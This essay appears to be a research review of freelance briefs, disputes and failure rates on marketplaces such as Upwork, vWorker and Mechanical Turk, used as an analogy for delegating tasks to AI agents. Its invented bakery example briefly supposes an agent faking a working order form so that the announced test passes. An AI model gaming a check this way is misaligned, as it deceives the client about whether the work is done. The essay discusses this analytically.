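# What freelance dispute records reveal about underspecified tasks delegated to AI agents

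## How freelance work is briefed, accepted and disputed

Freelance marketplaces are websites where clients, either individuals or firms, hire self-employed workers for single pieces of work, such as a logo or a small program. The client and freelancer are usually strangers, often in different countries, and most of what the freelancer knows about the job comes from the brief, which is the client's written description of the work plus any attached files. The size of this market is uncertain. Fairwork (2025), a research project on conditions in platform work, cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online workers and an International Labour Organization count of 283 web-based labour platforms, 181 of them for freelancing.

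Some of these jobs end in cancellation, refusal to pay or a formal dispute. These failures are relevant beyond freelance marketplaces because people now delegate work to AI agents in much the same way. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task and returns a result. The user often types a few lines, leaves, and then has to judge the result.

### A $300 website

In an invented example, a baker posts a brief for a five-page website built from attached photos and text. The baker writes that the contact page needs a form for ordering cakes and that the contact details are on the attached menu. The customer should see a thank-you message after pressing "Send", and the baker will test this before paying. Several freelancers bid, each with a price and a short introduction, and the baker picks one who offers to do the whole job for a fixed $300.

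The baker and the freelancer agree on one milestone, which is a part of a fixed-price job with its own description and payment. A bigger job would have several. Before work starts, the baker pays the $300 into escrow, where a third party holds it until the client accepts the work or someone settles a dispute. Upwork, one of the largest marketplaces, now calls this money "project funds". Upwork offers freelancers payment protection if the client funded the milestone in advance, the freelancer delivered through the site's submission button, and the work matches the milestone description. Because of the last condition, a description that the baker typed in a few minutes becomes the standard for judging the work in a dispute.

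Ten days later the freelancer submits the deliverable, a finished website. Acceptance is the act or rule that makes a deliverable count as done and payment due. The baker can approve the site or ask for changes. If the baker does neither within the review period (14 days on Upwork), the money goes to the freelancer automatically. The baker submits a test order through the contact page and sees the thank-you message, but no order arrives in the bakery's inbox.

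After some irritable messages, the baker refuses to release the $300, and the freelancer files a dispute, a formal challenge to payment, refund or completion. Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute* describes the next steps on that marketplace. The client either approves the payment or declines it, giving reasons and documents. Upwork's staff then review what both sides have sent and propose a resolution, which either side may reject. This is mediation, in which a third party helps but cannot impose a result. If it fails, the dispute can go to arbitration, in which a private third party makes a binding decision. Upwork sends these cases to an outside company, and the client and freelancer usually split the fee.

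### Five explanations for one missing order

The baker has a thank-you message and an empty inbox. Quite different histories could lie behind them.

Perhaps the form works but stores every order in the website's control panel, where the baker has never looked. The brief didn't ask for orders by email, but the baker expected them and would reject a site that didn't send them. Email delivery is therefore an implicit requirement, which is something the client expects but does not state, and would reject the work for lacking.

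Alternatively, the freelancer understood that orders should go by email but made an honest mistake about the address. The attached menu lists a general address at the top, which nobody checks any more, and a newer one for orders at the bottom. The freelancer used the top one. In this case, the brief covered the point, but its wording could be read two ways.

A freelancer who understood what the baker wanted but lacked the skill to produce it might have picked the right address and then set up the mail service badly, so that other mail systems discarded the messages as spam.

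The form might also send nothing. The freelancer knew the baker would press "Send" and look for a thank-you message, and so built a page that displays one and discards the order. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated instruction or check in a way that defeats its purpose.

Finally, the orders may be arriving, and the baker may be lying about the form to get the $300 back and keep the website, knowing that an outsider would find the complaint hard to disprove.

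An expert with access to the site could tell some of these cases apart in minutes, because a form that stores orders has different code from one that discards them. The freelancer's intent is harder to establish, because a form that discards orders could be a trick or a placeholder the freelancer forgot to finish. A freelancer who faked the form and one who honestly stored the orders in the control panel can both argue that the brief never asked for email, so their cases look identical if only the brief and the complaint survive.

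These failures have different remedies. In the cases of the control panel and the two addresses, the baker gave the freelancer an underspecified task, one whose instructions and context allow several materially different results. (Economists would call the agreement an incomplete contract, since it does not say what each side owes in every situation.) A fuller brief would have helped. So would a clarification question, which the freelancer asks the client to settle a missing or ambiguous requirement, such as "Which address should the orders go to?" But the freelancer who misread the menu saw only one address and had no reason to ask. A fuller brief or a question would do little for the freelancer who cannot configure email. To catch the faked form, the baker needs a better test, which in this case means checking the inbox before accepting the site.

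The most confident claim about how often each of these happens comes from John Rudikoff, a lawyer who runs Freelancers Union's legal clinic. In the union's *The Most Common Freelancer Mistakes*, Rudikoff writes that most freelance disputes come from vagueness and not from "bad people", and that poorly defined scope is probably the largest source of financial loss in freelance work. For example, a freelancer offers "branding support" and the client takes that to include unlimited revisions. The claim is plausible, and Rudikoff has seen a lot of disputes, but it is a professional opinion without counts, based on the people who seek out a lawyer. Rudikoff's "vagueness" also includes unclear deadlines and approval procedures, so it is a wider category than gaps in the description of the deliverable.

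Platforms sort their disputes by subject. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta (2024), in *Resolving disputes in mediated "gig" work*, studied the dispute team of a large, unnamed American platform. Disputes there concerned contracts that ended early, the quality of deliverables, unpaid or excessive bills, and poor communication. The platform would record the baker's case as a quality dispute, whichever of the five explanations was true.

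### What gets recorded, and what drops out

Anyone who wants to study failed freelance work has to rely on traces that people left for other purposes.

| Record | What it would mean in the baker's case | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | One side ended the contract before completion | Whether the work was bad, the baker lost interest or the freelancer disappeared |
| Rating | The baker gave two stars | Which fault cost the other three, and whether it was the freelancer's |
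| Rejection | The baker refused to pay for submitted work | Whether the work deserved it |
| Complaint | One side wrote to a public agency or an ombuds office | Often, the other side's account |
| Ruling | An arbitrator or panel decided who gets the $300 | Usually the reasons, and every case that ended sooner |

Dispute records probably lose the most cases before anyone files anything. A baker with a broken form may ask a nephew to fix it, or write off the $300. A freelancer who thinks the refusal is unfair may also keep quiet. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta point to signs that contractors hesitate to open a dispute because the client may retaliate with a bad rating, and ratings determine who gets the next job. They cite earlier research by Cameron and Rahman, who found that contractors sometimes cancel a project and return the client's money for the same reason. Such a job enters the statistics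 as a cancellation with a refund, and anyone counting would take it for a freelancer's failure, although the work may have been fine. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Upwork describes disputes as rare but gives no figure on its help page.

Some disputes also end without anyone deciding whether the work was any good. On Upwork, a client who ignores the dispute notice for five days loses the money by default. If both sides turn down arbitration, escrowed money goes back to the client, and if only one side pays for arbitration, that side gets the money. The platform that Corporaal and Lehdonvirta studied did not mediate contracts worth less than about $50, because a mediator's time cost more than that. Instead, it refunded the client and gave the freelancer a credit from its own funds.

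Even mediation may not involve a decision about the work. In a forum post, Dee S (2024), a client in a dispute over an hourly contract, quoted a message from Upwork's mediation team. The staff wrote that, as escrow agents, they had to stay neutral and could not make a judgment "based on the quality or completeness of work". One forum post is weak evidence of company policy, but it fits the official description if the staff propose a compromise rather than decide who was right.

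Germany has a similar example of disputes dropping out before a formal decision. In 2017 a group of platforms and the metalworkers' union IG Metall set up an ombuds office for crowdworkers, people who do online tasks through a platform. Its cases are between workers and platforms, not workers and individual clients, so they are only loosely comparable to the baker's dispute. According to Ombuds Blog's *German Crowdsourcing Ombuds Publishes First Annual Report* (2019), the office heard 31 cases in its first 14 months, settled 20 by mediation and had 3 still pending. By the end of 2020 the total was 48, according to Heiland's *Die Ombudsstelle Crowdwork* (2022). Heiland interviewed ten people from the platforms, the union and the industry association, who said that few cases reached the panel because the platforms usually settled once the office had passed a complaint on. A total of 48 cases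 in about three years, across platforms that included several large ones, therefore cannot measure how often workers felt badly treated.

Rulings therefore come from an unrepresentative sample of disputes. A case reaches a ruling only if it involves enough money to justify the fee and both parties think they can win. Clear-cut cases probably settle early, which would make ambiguous briefs more common among rulings than among failures in general, but the data to test this inference are not public.

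### Are the rulings secret?

It is unconfirmed whether the baker and the freelancer would have to keep their ruling secret if they went to arbitration under Upwork's terms. *Arbitration proceedings are confidential*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes an Upwork clause that makes all aspects of an arbitration, including the ruling, "strictly confidential". But the clause as quoted applies to arbitration "under this Section 14.4.1", and Section 14 appears to deal with claims against Upwork itself. A separate clause covers arbitration between client and freelancer. The part of it quoted in ConductAtlas' *Arbitrator award is final and enforceable by court* makes the award final and does not mention secrecy, and neither does Upwork's help page on arbitration. ConductAtlas has since withdrawn all the Upwork clauses it had published. According to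 its *Upwork Terms of Service*, the words quoted for eleven of them appear in none of its stored copies of the document.

Secrecy clauses are common enough in arbitration to have produced a body of law. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020) trace efforts in the United States to limit what people can find out about arbitration, and ask why companies silence the few consumers who file. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. Spitko (2024) discusses a California appeal in which the judges refused to send a lawyer's claim against her own firm to arbitration, partly because the firm's clause required strict confidentiality for the whole proceeding. They found that term unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce.

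No public dataset of rulings on freelance deliverables appears to exist. The closest material covers online purchases. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) uses 72,023 eBay disputes in which an arbitrator ruled for one side, and sellers won 59.6% of them. The paper excludes settlements, withdrawals and cases that one side lost by not replying, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all buyers' complaints that were unfounded. *CyberJurors* (2026) also covers online purchases, but it includes the rarely available written reasons of jurors, with 17 jurors per case. A buyer who receives the wrong kettle can point to the listing, whereas a client disputing freelance work has only the brief.

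Research on freelancing mostly depends on data obtained through private arrangements. *A Little Too Personal* (2022) analyses more than two million messages from 56,222 projects, which a leading platform supplied on condition that the researchers not name it. *When Does Dispute Resolution Substitute for a Reputation System?* (Burtch, Hong and Kumar, 2021) also uses proprietary data. Some freelance data are open, such as *Replication Data for the paper ‘Authenticity and personal signals increase hiring chances’* (Ilyés, O’Szabo and colleagues, 2026), but these concern who gets hired, not what happens to the work afterwards. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta ask platforms to publish at least aggregate figures on their disputes, partly so that freelancers can judge their chances before they file a dispute.

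### Why compare freelancers with AI agents

The case for the comparison is that the baker's brief would be the same if an AI agent were building the site. It would still omit email, the menu would still have two addresses, and the thank-you message would still be the only test the baker announced. Freelance records are evidence of what clients leave out when real money is at stake, and of what happens when the worker is a competent adult who has been a bakery customer. If such workers still deliver the wrong thing, part of the difficulty lies in the delegation rather than the worker.

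Freelance work and work delegated to AI agents have also begun to overlap. According to ConductAtlas, in July 2026 Upwork introduced trial terms that let users' AI agents search for jobs and draft proposals or messages for the user to confirm. The agents may not sign contracts or move money, and users are responsible for whatever their agents do.

The most obvious limit of the comparison is that freelancers and AI agents have different incentives. A freelancer who hides a fault, or accepts an unfair refusal without complaint, is often protecting a wage and a rating. An AI agent doesn't have these at stake in the same way. If an agent fakes the order form, the explanation has to come from how its developers trained it and what they rewarded, which freelance records don't cover. Client dishonesty is also mostly irrelevant to agents, because a client can't cheat an agent out of $300.

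Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on how quickly and cheaply a wrong guess can be fixed. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the top address on the menu is wrong, and that a freelancer would need two hours to reopen the job and fix it. Guessing then adds half an hour of rework on average, so a five-minute question is well worth asking. If an agent can make the same repair in two minutes, guessing adds thirty seconds on average, and the agent might do better to guess, show the result and fix it on request. This only works if the baker notices the mistake. If the thank-you message appears and the baker accepts the site without checking the inbox, the wrong guess loses the baker several weeks of cake orders, and cheap rework does not reduce that loss.

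## Failed projects on the vWorker marketplace

Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* (2014) analysed 785,325 projects from May 2001 to October 2012 on vWorker, a marketplace for small programming jobs that later merged with Freelancer.com. Prices ran from $1 to $30,000, with a mean of $146, so most of these jobs were smaller than the baker's website. Nearly all had a fixed price, and in 90% of them the client and freelancer (sometimes a small company) were in different countries. Of all the projects, 11.1% ended in cancellation and 14.0% failed.

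### What counted as a failure

Jørgensen counted a project as failed if one side cancelled it after the start, or if the client rated the freelancer 3 or lower out of 10. The threshold came from vWorker, which told clients to use a 3 ("poor") for a failed project. About 80% of the failures were cancellations. Jørgensen counted every other project as a success, so the 14% failure rate could be too high or too low.

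Some projects were cancelled without anyone having failed. Jørgensen cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who pointed out that cancelling a well-run project is right if the client no longer needs the result. This group would also include projects that freelancers cancelled and refunded to escape a bad rating.

Some bad deliverables also count as successes. If the baker had given the website ten out of ten before noticing the empty inbox, the job would have been recorded as a success. Jørgensen concedes that some successes would have been failures if clients had tested the work better. Freelancers who had done earlier projects but had no ratings went on to fail 27% of the time, almost twice the average, and Jørgensen infers that unhappy clients often leave no rating instead of a low one. The ratings clients do leave are also unreliable, because some gave an 8 or a 9 but wrote a comment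 that showed they were quite dissatisfied.

The data also contain no causes, so all five explanations for the baker's missing order would look alike in them.

### Estimating the risk before work starts

Jørgensen wanted to know how much of the risk a client could see at the start of a project, and so used only facts available then: the past records of both sides, whether they had worked together before, their locations, the price, and how the chosen bid compared with the others.

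The method was logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It starts with a constant and adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called a coefficient, for each feature of the project. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts the total, *s*, to a probability of failure. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a negative total gives a lower one.

Jørgensen estimated the coefficients from the 437,278 projects of 2001 to 2008 and kept the 348,047 projects of 2009 to 2012 for testing, since forecasts for new projects can only be based on older ones. The published coefficients are enough to work through the example of a $100 job between a client and freelancer in distant parts of the world who have never worked together. Both have good records, the freelancer has taken none of vWorker's skill tests, and the client did not pick a cheap bid.

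| Feature of the job | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.90 |
| Freelancer's past failure rate is below the median (5%) | −0.66 |
| Freelancer has taken no skill tests | +0.58 |
| Client's past failure rate is below the median (9%) | −0.64 |
| Chosen bid is at or above the average bid | −0.19 |
| Client and freelancer are in distant regions | +0.02 |
| Price of $100 (0.71 for each factor of ten, so 0.71 × 2) | +1.42 |
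| **Total** | **−2.37** |

High satisfaction scores on both sides add nothing to the total, because Jørgensen used them as the baseline. Region adds nothing either, because neither side comes from one with an unusually high failure rate. A total of −2.37 converts to a failure probability of about 8.5%. If the two people had worked together before, the total would drop by 1.74 and the probability would be about 1.6%.

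Jørgensen mostly reports these effects as odds ratios. Odds are the number of failures per success, so a failure probability of 8.5% means about 9.3 failures for every 100 successes. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds. A pair's shared history has an odds ratio of 0.17, the strongest effect in the study, which lowers 9.3 failures per 100 successes to about 1.6. Each tenfold rise in price has an odds ratio of 2.03, so the $100 job would have about 19 failures per 100 successes if it cost $1,000, or a failure probability of 16%.

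Jørgensen tested the risk estimates on 347,667 later projects, raising an alarm for any project with an estimated risk above 20%. The alarm caught 75% of the failures and was correctly not raised for 67% of the successes. But failures are rare, so most alarms were false. Of the 132,922 projects that triggered one, 26% failed, compared with 5.5% of the rest. A client could reasonably use such an alarm to decide which jobs to watch closely, but it would be a poor reason to cancel one.

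The percentages are also somewhat too high. Later projects with an estimated failure risk between 40% and 50% failed 32% of the time. The 8.5% and 1.6% in the example are therefore better for comparing two jobs than for predicting either one. The comparisons are fairly stable. Jørgensen obtained similar odds ratios from nearly every year of data when analyzed separately, and from a sample of about 60,000 projects in which no client or freelancer appeared twice.

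### The client's record matters as much as the freelancer's

A freelancer's low past failure rate multiplies the odds that a project fails by 0.52, and a client's multiplies them by 0.53. When Jørgensen re-estimated the coefficients using all the projects, both figures were 0.51. A client's past failure rate is therefore about as useful as a freelancer's for predicting whether a project will fail.

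Jørgensen suggests, "with some care", that a skilled client is almost as important as a skilled freelancer. This would fit the idea that many failures begin with the brief. However, clients also had a large say in what counted as a failure, because they gave the ratings and could cancel projects. A client might have a poor record because of vague briefs, harsh ratings, frequent changes of mind or unusually difficult projects. Any of these would probably carry over to the next job and make the client's record a good predictor of its outcome.

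The coefficients for newcomers help a little in choosing between these explanations. The table below shows the $100 job between strangers with one thing changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Estimated risk of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| The client is new to the marketplace | 10.8% |
| The client's past failure rate is at or above the median | 15.1% |
| The freelancer's past failure rate is at or above the median | 15.3% |
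| The freelancer is new to the marketplace | 24.2% |

New freelancers are by far the riskiest group, but new clients do better than experienced clients with a poor record. If clients mostly failed because they had not yet learned to write a brief, new clients should do worst. The pattern looks more like a lasting difference between clients, with new clients being a mix of good and bad ones who don't yet have a record to tell them apart. That difference could equally be in how they write briefs or in how readily they cancel.

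Clients also influence the outcome through the bid they choose. Choosing a bid at or above the average lowered the odds of failure by 17% compared with choosing one at least 20% below the average. The effect was slight for jobs under $100, but for jobs over $1,000 the odds were 35% lower. Jørgensen's main explanation is the "winner's curse": when several people bid, the cheapest is often the one who most underestimated the work. That freelancer has to save time somewhere, and Jørgensen notes a belief among researchers that they cut back on whatever the client specified least fully, such as ease of use. A low price could plausibly lead in this way to a deliverable that matches the brief but lacks an implicit requirement, though the vWorker data cannot confirm this.

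### Do repeat pairs share unstated expectations?

Repeat pairs may succeed more often because they have less to explain to each other. A freelancer who has already built one website for the baker knows which inbox the baker reads. If that were the reason, the odds ratio of 0.17 would measure the value of shared context, and would be strong evidence that missing context causes jobs between strangers to fail.

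There is a simpler explanation, which is that pairs who fail rarely work together again. Jørgensen makes this point too, and treats the earlier project as a realistic test of the freelancer that only those who did well got past. (Jørgensen also mentions trust as a possible factor.)

An invented example shows how much selection can lower the failure rate without any learning. Suppose 1,000 pairs of strangers each start a job. In 900 pairs the freelancer suits the client and fails one job in 100. In the other 100 the freelancer is a bad match and fails three jobs in four. These rates never change, however often a pair works together. The first round produces 84 failures, a rate of 8.4%. Suppose each pair takes another job if it succeeded and stops if it failed. The 916 pairs in the second round include 25 bad matches, and about 3.0% of the second jobs fail. By the third round the rate is 1.5%.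 The fall from 8.4% to 1.5% is about the same as that between the strangers and the repeat pair in Jørgensen's model.

Real matches are unlikely to divide as neatly into good and terrible as those in the example, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But real clients are also pickier than the example's clients, since they don't rehire everyone whose work was merely acceptable. Jørgensen's model accounts for each freelancer's general record, but a freelancer with an excellent record can still be wrong for a particular client. The check on projects with no repeated clients or freelancers doesn't rule out selection either, because a job drawn at random from a long partnership still comes from a partnership that lasted.

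Repeat jobs may also be easier, since some are presumably small changes to a program the freelancer wrote. And a client who likes a freelancer may sort out a problem by message when a new client would cancel.

Jørgensen also found that projects between clients and freelancers in distant regions did not fail significantly more often than projects within the same region (odds ratio 1.02). This counts mildly against missing shared context as the main explanation, because if unstated expectations caused most failures, people from distant regions should have failed more often, having less in common. The highest failure rates were in projects where the client and freelancer both came from South Asia. This evidence is only indirect, because region is a crude measure of shared assumptions, and clients who hire abroad may write fuller briefs to compensate.

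A proper test would need some measure of the client's brief, such as its length, clarity or completeness, and Jørgensen's model has none. If repeat pairs did just as well as before when their briefs got shorter, that would suggest they had learned to fill the gaps in them.

Gefen, Gefen and Carmel (2016), in *How project description length and expected duration affect bidding and project success*, measured description length using 2005 and 2006 data from a similar marketplace where clients could refuse to pay for work they disliked. The median description had 241 words, and projects with longer descriptions were more likely to end with the client agreeing to pay. This fits the view that fuller briefs prevent failures, but length is a poor measure of completeness. The baker could add 200 words on colours and fonts and still forget to mention email. Gefen and colleagues also treat a longer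 description as a sign of a bigger project. They found that bigger projects succeeded more often, whereas Jørgensen found that expensive projects failed more often. The two studies define success differently and control for different things, which may explain the conflict, but the conflict is still a reason not to rely heavily on either result about size.

The vWorker data are compatible with two explanations for the repeat-pair effect, which have different implications for AI agents. If pairs succeed because they learn each other's expectations, an agent should do better when it keeps notes from earlier jobs for the same client. If clients simply drop the freelancers who disappoint them, such notes would add little, and a client would gain more by trying several agents on real work and keeping the best one.

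### Unwritten expectations on Upwork

*Two to Tango?* (Claussen, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020), a study of Upwork, starts from the idea of a psychological contract, meaning what each side believes the other owes it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A breach occurs when one side feels that the other has not met such an obligation. The idea is broader than an implicit requirement, which concerns the deliverable. A freelancer may expect a client to be supportive and to leave the details of the work alone. *Making Gig Work Work*, a summary from ESSEC, the business school where Khashabi teaches, describes clients who see the freelancer as an outside resource and feel little commitment in return.

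The data covered more than 143,000 transactions between over 49,000 freelancers and 76,000 clients. After each project, both sides rated its success from 1 to 5. The researchers compared ratings across types of contract. They were especially interested in hourly contracts because these let clients use Upwork's Work Diary, which records keystrokes and takes six screenshots an hour while the freelancer logs time.

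Claussen and colleagues found that both clients and freelancers rated hourly projects, which involve closer monitoring, as less successful. Both also gave lower ratings when a client had several freelancers on one project, which makes it easy to compare them. These results contradict agency theory, which economists often use to analyse hiring. In that theory, the client cannot see how hard the worker is trying, so monitoring should make at least the client happier. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to friction that arises when close monitoring and comparison break the freelancer's unwritten expectations, which spoils the project for the client as well. *What drives project success in online labour markets?* (Seifried, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version of the same work. The ESSEC summary of it mentions lower ratings on hourly projects only for clients, so the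 result for freelancers may be the less prominent of the two.

Some of the other findings resemble Jørgensen's. Freelancers and clients who had worked well together before gave higher ratings, though the same selection problem applies. Projects that needed a wider range of skills got lower ratings from both sides. One client told the researchers that "the larger the project and the longer it is, the more can go wrong", and now splits big jobs into small pieces for specialists.

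The study's main weakness is that it offers breach as an explanation for the ratings but did not measure it. The transaction data contain scores and contract types but no record of what either side expected. The scores were mostly high and came from completed projects, so they are better evidence of how pleasant a finished job was than of how often jobs fail. Most of Jørgensen's failures were cancellations, which such ratings would largely miss.

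Other explanations fit the low ratings on hourly jobs about as well. Huang and Wang's (2023) *Contract Choice, Moral Hazard, and Performance Evaluation* covers data analytics projects on Upwork, where clients also gave lower ratings on hourly contracts. Huang and Wang had predicted this from moral hazard, the temptation to put in less effort when someone else bears the cost. A freelancer paid by the hour earns more by working slowly, and a distant client has trouble telling slow work from hard work. The ratings gap was smaller on projects that required intermediate or expert skills. Moral hazard explains why clients would be unhappy, but less obviously why freelancers would be, so the lower ratings from freelancers, if they hold up, favour breach as the explanation.

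A third possibility is that clients choose hourly contracts for the jobs they find hardest to describe, since it is difficult to agree a fixed price for undefined work. Gefen and colleagues note that in conventional software outsourcing, riskier projects are more likely to be paid by time. If Upwork's clients do the same, hourly jobs would disappoint both sides because the tasks were vague from the start, even without screenshots. Researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from that of vague tasks by comparing similar hourly jobs with and without the Work Diary. The explanation also affects what carries over to AI agents, which have no obvious reason to mind screenshots but would face the same vague tasks.

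## Rejected tasks and unstated rules in client instructions

The vWorker and Upwork data do not include the clients' briefs, so we cannot tell from the data which requirements were missing. Researchers have studied instructions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small jobs such as labelling a photo or answering a survey, often for less than a dollar. A client, called a "requester", posts a task with instructions, and any eligible worker can take it. Amazon's terms let the client reject finished work without giving a reason, pay nothing and still keep the work. Amazon does not step in if the worker objects.

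### Rejection without a reason

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The comments came from an earlier experiment in which the workers discussed plain-English summaries of eight parts of Amazon's terms. Rejection was the subject of 437 comments, but 303 of those came from discussions of the two parts about rejected work, so the count doesn't measure how common unfair rejection is. The sample probably also leans towards unhappy workers, and it includes no clients.

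The comments are more useful as descriptions of how rejections happen. Workers accepted that clients should reject careless work, but they complained about other rejections. One client refused to pay a worker for skipping the translation part of a survey that had no translation part. Another worker described clients whose only explanation was "invalid". McInnis and colleagues list unclear evaluation criteria among seven sources of risk for workers. Clients applied unpublished standards and often did not explain them afterwards, so a worker could not do better next time. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a later survey, found the same frustration with unexplained rejections.

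A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which clients use to decide who may take their tasks. To protect themselves, workers look for short tasks with standards that are easy to meet, and some aim at whatever part of the standard they can see. One worker used a character counter to write exactly 50 characters more than a task's minimum. The answer may have been good, but the client presumably set the minimum to get thoughtful answers, and the worker was focused on length. This seems a predictable response when a client hides most of the standard and punishes failure heavily.

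### Instructions that look clear

Workers disagree about how bad the instructions are. *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) reports a survey of 100 workers on CrowdFlower, a similar marketplace. About half said that more than 30% of the tasks they worked on were unclear, and about 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across.

Workers were more favorable when they rated particular tasks. Gadiraju and colleagues had workers rate the clarity of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks from 2013 and 2014, with five raters per task, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) took one task from each of 135 randomly chosen clients and showed screenshots of each task to three workers. The average score for vocabulary, logical order and description of the data wanted was 4.10 out of 5.

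Wu and Quinn had expected lower scores and suggest several reasons for the high ones. The raters looked at the tasks but did not have to do them. Clients who wrote bad instructions may have got bad results and left the marketplace. Confusing tasks may also be rare but memorable.

Another likely reason is that readers notice a confusing sentence much more easily than a missing one. The baker's brief for the $300 website would score well on all three of Wu and Quinn's measures because its words are simple, its order is sensible, and it describes a test. But nothing in it would make a rater think of email. Clarity ratings therefore probably miss many implicit requirements, and high ratings are weak evidence that instructions are complete.

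A checklist is a better way to find gaps. Wu and Quinn had an expert compare the 135 tasks with seven pieces of standard advice for clients. Most tasks followed six of them, and 81% of the clients explained clearly what workers should enter. But 77% did not explain what would lead them to accept or reject the work. This omission is serious because the instructions are the nearest thing to a contract on the marketplace.

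*What Is Unclear?* (Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) applied a longer checklist to 1,332 task descriptions from the collection that Gadiraju and colleagues had used. Workers rated how strongly they agreed that a description had each flaw, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper counted a 3, the middle of the scale, as a flaw. The last column below gives the result if only a 4 or 5 counts.

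| Flaw in the description | Share with a score of 3 to 5 | Share with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptance criteria | 52% | 25% |
| Steps not specified | 50% | 25% |
| Resources not specified | 50% | 25% |
| Desired result not specified | 47% | 31% |
| Format of the result not specified | 41% | 23% |
| Important terms not defined | 41% | 34% |
| Difficult wording | 32% | 27% |

The ranking of the seven flaws is unreliable because the most common one is missing acceptance criteria under the first count and undefined terms under the second, but all seven are common under both. The descriptions averaged about 23 words, so they were probably the short summaries that workers see before opening a task. The full instructions may have filled some of the gaps.

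### Software contests on TopCoder

Mechanical Turk tasks are much smaller than the jobs people usually give to freelancers or AI agents. TopCoder tasks are closer in size. TopCoder runs contests in which programmers and designers submit competing solutions to a client's problem, and the best ones win money. In *An Empirical Study on Task Documentation in Software Crowdsourcing on TopCoder*, Vaz, Steinmacher and Marczak followed 20 software professionals who each chose two tasks as part of a graduate course. The professionals had 12 years of experience on average but were new to such contests. They kept diaries, answered questionnaires and reread the task documents at the end.

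Again, the general ratings were better than the details. In the first round, 18 of the 20 called the documentation good or better, and in the second round 13 did. In that second round nine people submitted nothing, and three of them blamed missing information in the description. (Lack of time was the most common reason.)

Their diaries and comments describe specific gaps in the clients' instructions. One participant wanted to know who would use the product, in order to choose suitable wording. Another spent hours finding out that a task required an Ethereum wallet (a program for holding cryptocurrency), which the description did not mention. A third could not tell whether clients wanted a file from a specific design program or an ordinary image. Several asked for acceptance criteria or wanted to know how the client would pick a winner.

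A year later, Vaz and colleagues asked ten other professionals to check their TopCoder tasks against a list of useful items. All ten found instructions for submitting the work, and nearly all found acceptance and testing criteria. Yet some complained that the documents were a mess, and some of the information was in the contest's discussion forum or on other websites. A worker can therefore miss a requirement even when it is written down, as happened with the newer email address at the bottom of the baker's menu.

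These are small groups from one course, and TopCoder usually helps define and split up the tasks. Clients who write instructions without that help might leave different gaps, and probably more.

### A rule about AI that nobody wrote down

All the studies discussed so far rely on data from the people doing the work. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, asked both freelancers and clients whether freelancers may use AI and whether they should tell the client. The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100. They then surveyed 145 clients, collected the rules on AI that these clients had written, and showed the rules to a new group of 100 freelancers. The freelancers and clients had not worked with each other, so the study compares two groups rather than the two sides of particular jobs.

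About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. Many clients never raised the subject, and those who did so before signing a contract usually conveyed only "a general vibe" of approval or disapproval. As of 2025, Upwork had no general guideline on freelancers' use of AI.

Freelancers looked for clues instead. One said a client who wanted 500 Excel tasks done by the next Wednesday had given "a clear green light for AI". Another, who also worked as an instructor, could tell when students used AI and assumed clients could too. If clients said nothing, this freelancer took it as "a silent 'yes'". Nearly two thirds of the freelancers believed clients could usually spot AI use. The clients were less sure, rating their own ability at 3.1 out of 5 on average. Some clients whose silence freelancers took for consent may therefore not have noticed the AI use.

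Clients and freelancers gave fairly similar answers about whether AI was allowed. About 78% of clients would allow it, and 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers differed more on disclosure. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to mention AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. If these clients and freelancers were paired at random, about 24% of the pairs would have a client who expected to be told about AI use and a freelancer who would not mention it unasked.

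Most of the freelancers who did not mention AI were not trying to hide anything. One compared raising the subject to discussing with a boss which software to use for emails, which would be "weird". It is less clear why clients left AI out of their briefs. Many probably took it for granted that an honest freelancer would mention it, so they saw no need to say so. If so, each side had a default that it did not see as a choice, and neither had a reason to ask.

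#### Written rules left gaps too

Written rules still left room for disagreement. Some clients told freelancers to use AI "with common sense", or banned it for "sensitive topics" without defining them. Some policies that banned AI still allowed it for drafting. Others permitted it only for minor tasks, but clients and freelancers disagreed about which tasks were minor. Clients considered coming up with ideas a major task, while many freelancers considered it minor. Freelancers also considered drafting emails minor, but clients said it depended on the recipient.

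Hwang and colleagues sorted the clients' policies into five levels, from a complete ban on AI to full automation, and had each of the new freelancers interpret one policy from each level. On average, the freelancers read the strict policies too loosely and the permissive ones too strictly. Guessing alone would produce part of this pattern, because a complete ban can only be misread too loosely and full automation only too strictly. Comparing the two strictest levels is more informative, and it suggests that partial permission was harder to understand than a ban. The average error was 0.74 standard deviations for policies that allowed AI for minor tasks and 0.38 for complete bans, even though a ban leaves more room to err on the loose side.

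Bans caused a different problem. Clients expected a freelancer who broke one to say so, but freelancers often saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would prove the offence. Freelancers who had worked under explicit AI policies before interpreted new ones more accurately, which suggests that people can learn these conventions.

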